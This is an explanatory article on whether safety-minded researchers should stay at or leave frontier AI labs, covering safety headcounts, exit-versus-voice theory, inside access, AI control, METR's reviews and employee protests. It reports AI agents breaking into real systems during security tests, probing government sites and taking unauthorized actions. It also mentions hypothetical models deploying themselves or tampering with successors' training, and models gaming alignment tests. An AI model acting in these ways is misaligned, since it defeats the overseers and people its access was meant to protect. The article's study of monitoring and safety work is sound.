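# Staying at or Leaving a Frontier AI Lab: The Choice Facing Safety-Focused Researchers

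## The choice and the people who face it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Each leading lab employs some people whose main aim, whatever their job title, is to lower the risk of serious harm from AI. Many of these safety-focused researchers believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They can stay and work on the safety of a product they fear, or leave and work elsewhere to reduce the danger.

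Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to several former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership took safety too lightly and did not trust it with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and a stock market listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' returns with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Some of Anthropic's former allies now make the same complaint about it that its founders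 made about OpenAI.

### What safety staff do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that this method made models more useful as well as easier to control, so it arguably sped up the whole field. A single project can be partly safety work and partly capabilities work, which is work whose main effect is to make models more powerful.

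Interpretability researchers study the numbers and connections inside a model that produce its answers, to learn what it is doing without relying on what it writes about itself. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities by checking whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own. They have to test persistently, because a model that fails at a task when asked once may succeed with better tools and more attempts. Anthropic's Mythos has already found thousands of unknown flaws across the major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks on them, sometimes for under $50 a run, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies.

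Safeguards teams build and test the protections around a model once people are using it, and security staff protect the trained model's files from theft. Anthropic also lists independent evaluators that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the nonprofit METR.

Much of the work is writing. Staff have to draft and revise their company's safety framework, a published set of rules saying which safeguards the company will have in place before its models reach given levels of danger. They also have to report on whether the company has kept to it. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a typical example of this writing. In March 2026, staff sent the leadership an internal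 report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve the company's safeguards. The public version of the roadmap is redacted, but every full-time employee can read all of it.

Most lab employees do none of this. 80,000 Hours judges that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly make the company more successful and bring more powerful AI sooner.

### How many people do this work

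There is no agreed count of people working on AI safety. The most detailed estimate is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By this count, only about one in seven technical safety researchers works at the three leading labs, and the UK AI Security Institute employs more than any of them, at 50.

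McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and described the final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess". The count included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Some readers disputed the figures. One estimated that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the current ones were also 50 to 100 percent too low.

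Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, found many more safety staff at the labs but still thought the number alarmingly low. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

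The two estimates of OpenAI's safety staff, 15 and 200, probably differ because they define "safety" differently. According to Mentat, Olson's column doesn't define the word, which can cover content moderation and policy as well as alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a narrower count that is close to McAleese's. He told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work) had shrunk from about 30 to about 16.

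The evidence on xAI is even thinner. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team there, but xAI was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Other measures have the same weakness. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at publications instead of people and finds that the share of safety work at Anthropic is falling steadily, but acknowledges that the product side may simply have become more vocal. *Safety Research & Resources* cites a higher estimate from 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, which includes academics and researchers at the big labs whom narrower counts miss. These figures support only order-of-magnitude estimates of dozens to hundreds of people inside the labs and one or a few thousand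 worldwide.

### People who expect danger and stay

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both were responding to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote. Axios published all three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

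The 10 percent is a personal judgement rather than a calculation, and Marks's remark about seniority is only his own impression of his colleagues. The figure is not unusual, however. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Some critics think the labs talk up the danger to raise their valuations and encourage rules that favour incumbents. That may explain some executives' speeches, but it is a poor explanation of why a safety lead would announce that his employer has no plan.

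One explanation for why they stay is the theory that Coxon said prevails at Anthropic, that no rival will act as responsibly, so the best chance of a good outcome is for Anthropic to get there first. Marks also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Staying does not have to mean approval. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI.

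Others draw the opposite conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. In October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

The two camps disagree about whether one person's presence at a lab raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. A high estimate of the danger cannot settle this, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has equally strong reasons to work wherever they can lower it most and to avoid raising it.

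### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for such decisions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer changes brands, an employee resigns or a citizen emigrates. Hirschman called this exit. Or they can stay and try to fix things by complaint, proposal or protest, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but management learns little from it because it sees numbers fall without learning why. People who use voice give their reasons, but this takes time and sometimes harms their standing.

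Researchers who leave a lab can end up in quite different places. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it favoured "shiny products" over safety, and joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) recounts. Coxon left the AI industry altogether, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Both men gave their reasons in public, so their exits were also a way of speaking out.

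Political scientists later modeled Hirschman's argument as a simple game, which shows why the threat of exit strengthens voice. An employee objects to a company policy. For the employee, staying under the unchanged policy is worth 0, getting the policy changed is worth 1, speaking up reduces the payoff by *c*, and the best option elsewhere is worth *E*. For the company, keeping the policy is worth 1 and keeping the employee is worth *L*.

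If *E* is below 0, the employee will stay whatever happens, and the company can ignore the complaint. If *E* is above 0, the threat to leave is credible. The company then has to choose between the policy and the employee, and it gives up the policy only if *L* is greater than 1. An employee who expects it to do so will speak up if 1 − *c* is greater than *E*. Otherwise the employee leaves without speaking up.

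Voice therefore works for people who are willing to leave and whom the company badly wants to keep. Some evidence suggests that top AI researchers are in that position. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after scientists has driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. But these are the scientists labs need to build better models. A safety researcher whose project the company could do without has a smaller *L* and less bargaining power. Labs also have limits on what they will tolerate. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi reads the firings as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI will accept, while the company said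 the reason was a breach of trust.

The same game shows that easy exit can do damage. When *E* is large, people leave without arguing first. Hirschman worried that those who care most about quality leave soonest. Parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one are often those who would have fought hardest to improve it, and once they have gone, the school can decline with less opposition. If a lab's most worried employees leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average.

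Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, leads members to put off leaving in the hope that things will improve, and meanwhile to put more effort into voice, or pushing for change from within. Loyalty can also keep people too long. Hirschman considered organisations whose failures harm everyone, members or not. Resigning from one does not protect a person from the harm, and the worse the organisation becomes, the more its members feel they must stay to prevent something worse. Frontier labs fit this description closely, since an AI catastrophe would harm former employees as well as current ones. Researchers who feel needed may be right, but the feeling may equally keep them at the lab after they have lost their influence.

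### What would have happened otherwise

Judging one person's influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose a lab hires a tester who finds nine dangerous flaws in a model before release, and the runner-up for the job would have found seven. Hiring the tester made a difference of two flaws. Replaceability is the extent to which whoever took the job instead would have done the same work, and here it is high. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, the difference would have been nine. A full comparison would also include what the tester and the runner-up would each have done elsewhere. For example, a runner-up who goes to METR instead may find flaws there.

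Some people use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, arguing that taking the job does no harm if someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A job offer is evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, so hiring them for harmful work could increase the harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so that one more recruit increases the total work done. Replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight, and ordinary morality counts against doing harmful work even when others would do it. The first two points are also reasons not to resign from a good safety post, because a lab short of talent will not fully replace the person who leaves.

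### Main events, 2020 to 2026

Departures and public statements came faster in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention to AI risk that September. In December, another former Anthropic researcher, Shaya Zarkesh, wrote to ex-colleagues that the company's safety example may have little effect on rival labs without trust and cooperation (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*).

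| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | A group leaves OpenAI; seven of its members found Anthropic in 2021 | Nolan |
| 2023 | Anthropic publishes a safety framework; OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce similar ones within about a year | 80,000 Hours |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigns and moves to Anthropic | Fortune |
| May 2024 | After a public outcry, OpenAI stops using financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company | 80,000 Hours |
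| August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo says that about half of OpenAI's AGI-safety staff have gone | Fortune |
| February 2026 | The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | State of AI |
| July 2026 | A review finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause | Future of Life Institute |
| July 2026 | More than 1,300 lab employees call for tools to slow automated AI development | Nolan |
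| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | State of AI |
| September 2026 | Chief executives of frontier labs call for a slowdown | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI fires three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information | Curi |
| 8 October 2026 | Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave frontier labs | Bengio's own essay |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files publicly for its share sale | Anthropic |
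| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading; more than 100 people protest outside its headquarters | Nolan |
| December 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic becomes public | EconoTimes |

A researcher deciding whether to stay has to answer roughly these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Which safety work needs access that only a lab can give?
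2. Can employees change what their company does?
3. Does it help the world to have a careful company among the leaders?
4. Do safety commitments hold once rivals threaten to get ahead?
5. What became of safety work at labs after earlier departures and reorganisations?
6. What have the people who left achieved?
7. What does leaving cost, and what does staying cost?
8. Given all that, what would have to happen for this particular person to leave?

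## What safety work can be done only from inside

The first argument for staying is that some safety work requires things only a lab has: unreleased models, the records and inner workings of those models, large amounts of computing power, knowledge of how the systems are built, and the authority to turn on a safeguard. The argument weakens as outsiders gain access to these things, and their access grew considerably in 2026.

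### What insiders have, and how much of it outsiders have gained

A lab's staff work with a model well before the public does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a system known only as Model 2, which the company was using internally and had not released. Some of the worst risks arise at this stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised deployment of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests frontier models itself, notes that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release, when it was too late to catch either problem.

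Some outside evaluators now get access to models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the labs, and no power over Anthropic that Anthropic could not take back. That is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but it matters less to someone who only wants to study an unreleased model.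 Very few positions offer that access, though, and most outside researchers still have to wait for the release.

Training records are harder to share. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Staff had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. No outside group could have done this, because none has the transcripts. But the staff noticed the gap only because they were assembling material to send to METR.

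Outsiders can study the internals of open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a partial substitute for those of a lab's closed models. Academics can do good interpretability research this way, but they can't learn from a downloaded model how a lab's closed model came to behave as it does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to game them. Someone who can inspect the training has a better chance of finding out.

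Computing power matters most for work on large models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, observes that interpretability has been moving toward work that needs more of it. One reader with experience of labs wrote that their infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more tiresome, and that avoiding the infrastructure is often the most productive approach. Another, also with experience of labs, replied that labs let people run many more small experiments too, and remembered teams at Microsoft that had the equivalent of about two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, which is less than a student can rent. An outsider who studies small models probably loses little, but one who needs to know whether a method still works at the largest scale needs a lab or a very generous funder.

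It is hard to learn from outside how a lab works in practice. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether its monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to bad behaviour. Embedded evaluators can learn this, but they cannot always share it. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

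Outsiders have had good ideas without inside knowledge. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* claims that most of the promising research programmes began outside the labs, which adopted them later. Its main example is AI control, the study of safety measures that should hold even if a model is misaligned and trying to get round them. Redwood Research, a small independent group, pioneered it. Labs also tend to assign new staff to existing programmes, which makes them a poor place for a researcher with an unusual idea.

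The last advantage of insiders, the authority to put a safeguard into use, is the one outsiders have narrowed least. An outsider has to publish, then hope that the right person at the lab reads the paper and can persuade colleagues. An insider has far fewer steps to go through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company disclosed the July incidents, lists the changes the company had already made, and Cotra reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed part of their training to improve safety. Evaluators can press for changes. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but METR cannot put safeguards into use itself.

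### Ten people on the inside

This kind of authority matters most at a company that would otherwise do very little about safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research examined that case in his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He began with the most careful developer he could imagine, one that wanted less than a 1 percent chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if the AI tried hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubted that competition would let anyone be so careful, and expected developers to be in a great hurry, some of them reasonable and some not. He thought safety researchers spent too much time planning for a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

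The company in his essay is hurried and unreasonable. It talks about the dangers of AI but does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously. They can build things without asking much permission, as people at start-ups often can, but they have little political capital. They keep their jobs as long as leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

The ten have little computing power, so their safety measures must use little of it. The measures must also demand very little of other teams, because the company will remove any safeguard that makes another team's work harder. Anything that affects other people's work must therefore be simple, though a system that only the ten use can be as complicated as they like. Shlegeris favours control techniques partly because a single team can often handle most of the complexity itself.

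Within those limits, the ten have the same options as the staff of a responsible company. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make the leadership more willing to act. They can install safeguards that make the AI less likely to escape or do other serious damage. They can also do alignment research, aiming for a model they could trust as much as possible. Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero," that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and that every major developer should have at least a few.

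He also wants outsiders to help the ten insiders, since far more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside a careless company than inside it. If the careless company is clearly in the lead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps put safety research that the leader could adopt ahead of reducing the risks from their own products. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the ten should leave research for the world at large to people elsewhere and concentrate on keeping their own employer from causing a disaster.

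Estimates of how much of the company's computing power the ten researchers would get range from 0.3 to 3 percent. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips. An equal share for the ten would be 1 percent, or 100 chips each. Shlegeris imagined 3 percent, or 300 chips each. The person who had talked him up to that figure explained in the comments that some of what the ten want, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models, would seem sensible to colleagues for other reasons too, and so might attract extra resources. A critic who drew on experience at Google also started at 1 percent but lowered it to 0.3 percent, or 30 chips each, because safety teams use less computing power than teams building new models and the company presumably thinks their work less useful. Another reader thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had ever promised its Superalignment team.

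The critic did not think the tenfold difference between these estimates was decisive, because useful safety work is possible on 0.3 percent. The critic's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone else's work undisturbed. Large software systems are complicated and under many constraints. Another reader added that they often only just work, so anyone who wants to change one should offer some benefit in return for the risk of breaking it. Even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time, and in a fast-moving company of more than a thousand people, information is hard to get unless someone makes an effort to spread it.

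One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most. The critic also conceded that the ten could monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, by checking records of what the models had done, and that few people would mind, especially if the same checks produced something else the company wanted. This concession matters because monitoring is central to what Shlegeris wants the ten to do. The objection is much stronger against safeguards that stop a model mid-task, since these interrupt whoever set the task.

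The ten might fail for other reasons. Commenters suggested that the company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because such people cause trouble, or move its most advanced project into a small trusted group. It might also refuse to let the ten publish evidence of danger. Ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. Some of the ten would need political skill and a lot of persistence, which even a commenter sympathetic to the essay said were not typical of people in the field.

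Shlegeris exempted Anthropic from his argument because he thought many people there would try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway, so one more person would add much less. The headcounts in the previous section are consistent with this, with one estimate of about 40 full-time technical safety researchers at Anthropic and another of two or three safety staff at xAI. Someone who joins a team of two may get safeguards installed that nobody else would have attempted, but on a team of 40 they are more likely to speed up work already under way. Shlegeris still thought Anthropic might be a good employer for someone doing research that other companies could use.

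When people at companies with very few safety staff told Shlegeris that they were thinking of leaving, he usually advised against it, depending on their skills. In his experience, most of those who had left had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. His advice is uncomfortable because following it means staying where they have the fewest allies and giving up research they would prefer in order to get simple safeguards installed.

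### Cheap measures that other companies can adopt

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has made the best-known case for working there. In an interview that July with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he described three ways a company can reduce risk if it has some of the most powerful or most popular models.

The company can develop safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for a competitive business, and then get other companies to adopt them. It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit better people, which pushes rivals to compete on safety. It can also study how its models behave in tests and in real use and publish what it learns, whatever its rivals do.

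The first of these is closest to the daily work of a safety researcher. Karnofsky thinks that companies can improve safety a lot while giving up very little, and he compares the task to a farm animal campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. Karnofsky estimates that companies kept about half of the pledges, maybe more, and still considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He accepts that such measures only make a bad situation better, and that making the risk from AI really low will require government policy.

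The comparison also partly favours working outside, since the campaigners who developed the cage-free standard and pressed companies to accept it were outsiders. An independent group such as Redwood can also design cheap safeguards, and a lab might trust them more than safeguards from a competitor. Insiders are better placed to test a measure on a working product and prove that it is affordable. A company that doubts this may find such a test more persuasive than a paper.

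The recruiting argument depends more on the company than on any one researcher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it the "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that it works far better when the company is at the frontier. A safety researcher adds to it mainly by being good at the job and being seen to work there. Informing the world depends much more on individual staff, who have to run the studies, but the company decides what they may publish.

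Karnofsky volunteers that he has a conflict of interest. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a large financial stake in the company's success. He told Wiblin that nobody would see him as neutral even if he worked at a nonprofit, so he would lose little independence by joining Anthropic. Most researchers do have that independence to lose. Karnofsky did not claim that everyone should work there, and thought outside groups could do equally valuable work.

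### From research to released models

One of Karnofsky's examples, Constitutional Classifiers, went from research paper to product within months. These programs read what a user asks and what the model answers, and block exchanges that could help with harms such as building a biological weapon. Anthropic's researchers train them on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The company published the method early in 2025 and used it on a released model, Claude Opus 4, that May. The first version increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that increased it by about 1 percent. The new version screens every exchange with a simple check of the model's internal activity, and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

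This is the access argument at its strongest, because the researchers could read the model's internals, measure false alarms on real traffic and put the result into a product that millions of people use. The computing power needed also fell, as Karnofsky's theory requires, although such a measure can still be expensive in other ways. In the same reply to his critic, Amodei listed the company's biological safeguards among the safety decisions that had cost it a lot commercially, and said that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

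A security writer's reading of the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the disclosure that a classifier protecting against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. As a result, Anthropic took a less favourable view of its past risk in that area. Access lets safety staff catch such a failure, but only if someone is checking the safeguard properly.

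Another of Karnofsky's examples is Clio, a system that groups and summarises large numbers of conversations so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading private chats. Anthropic described it in December 2024 and runs it on real conversations with its released models. An outside group could copy the software but wouldn't have those conversations to analyse.

Redwood developed AI control outside the labs, but putting it into practice required a lab. Anthropic's risk report now describes monitoring of the same general kind, with automated checks on what the company's own AI agents have done and filters that can block some actions before they happen. These measures protect the company's internal use more than its released products.

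### What METR made of Anthropic's safety case

If inside work is as valuable as its defenders hope, it should be making models safer in ways outsiders can verify. Anthropic tried to present that evidence in its risk report. On misalignment, the report argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go wrong. It rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

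Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

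This counts against the claim that safety staff at Anthropic are currently preventing a disaster. Even Shlegeris's critic thought ten people could manage this kind of monitoring at a careless company, yet METR found it disappointing at a company with many times that number. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities as one reason for agreeing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. After another year of safety work at one of the best-staffed labs, METR still needed that reassurance, which becomes weaker as models become more capable.

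Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access, and safeguards can be stronger than the written argument for them. They also did not estimate how the models would have behaved without the alignment training, which a researcher would need to know to judge the value of having worked at the lab. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

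Someone who wants to stay can also read the findings as a list of work to do. If the main protection is that models cannot yet do serious damage, safeguards have to improve before that changes, and better monitoring has to come from people who can change the company's systems. This is a good reason to stay only if the researcher's projects improve the safeguards and the lab would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

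METR had much fuller access when it studied a different danger, that AI might take over and speed up AI research, and it reached a sharper conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A handful of outsiders can now find problems of this kind from Anthropic's private data, but fixing them is still up to the people who work there.

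## Whether staff can change what a company does

Safety staff can fix many small problems themselves, but only executives can delay a release, give up a contract or stop a training run. Another argument for staying is that worried employees can influence such decisions. Staff at AI companies have tried this several times since 2018, with very uneven results.

### Google's drone contract

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. The following April, employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, a little under 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

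In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It then published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons, though it would still work with armed forces in other ways. The employees won most of their first demand and a weaker version of the second. Giving up the contract also cost Google little. Managers had told staff it was worth $9 million, although internal emails showed that Google hoped it would grow to many times that.

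Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote at the time that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Project Maven had meanwhile continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest changed Google's conduct for years but had much less effect on what the Pentagon could buy.

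A later protest at Google DeepMind achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees, again about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Three months later, signatories told Time magazine they had received no meaningful response. The Maven protest had involved resignations and weeks of press coverage, while the DeepMind letter had circulated internally until Time reported it.

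### The letter that brought back a chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later employees wrote a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, and saying they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Within two days most of the directors were leaving and Altman had his job back, which he still holds three years later.

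This is the clearest case of staff power at a frontier lab. Nearly everyone signed. In terms of the game in the first section, the employees had an excellent outside option, because another employer was ready to hire them, and losing them would have left OpenAI worth very little. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

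The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 is an awkward precedent for safety-focused researchers. OpenAI's board answered to a nonprofit mission, not to shareholders, and was the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Its quarrel with Altman was about candour more than any particular safety decision, but the staff showed that the board could not dismiss him against their wishes. Employees can push a company in the direction most of them want, and most employees of a lab do not work on safety. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued publicly that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves.

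In June 2024, a much smaller group made a more modest request. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter demanding "a right to warn" the public, according to *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024). The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group wanted an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and protection for people who went public when such channels failed. A California law signed in September 2025 met part of this request by requiring the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel and forbidding them to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to the law.

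### *Pacing the Frontier*

By July 2026, staff were signing under their own names, alongside their bosses. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories on its first day. The number soon reached 1,171 and was above 1,300 by September. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed for Anthropic. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist and Google's head of AI safety also signed.

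The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary but, as Stan points out, did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

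OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Endorsing it required little of them, because the request was addressed to Washington. Anthropic had already urged an industry-wide pause in June (Fortune, 2026). On the day the statement appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace development. The CNN report of his remark, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), adds that Meta declined to comment and that Google had not yet replied.

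In September President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". It is uncertain whether the signatories' statement affected either the agreement or the refusal to slow down.

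So much of management signed the statement that it is hard to call it pressure on management. It probably did more to show employees what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Someone who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and several executives shared the worry, which makes it easier to raise objections at work. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

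### What caused the training pauses

Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and the company disclosed it on 18 August (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

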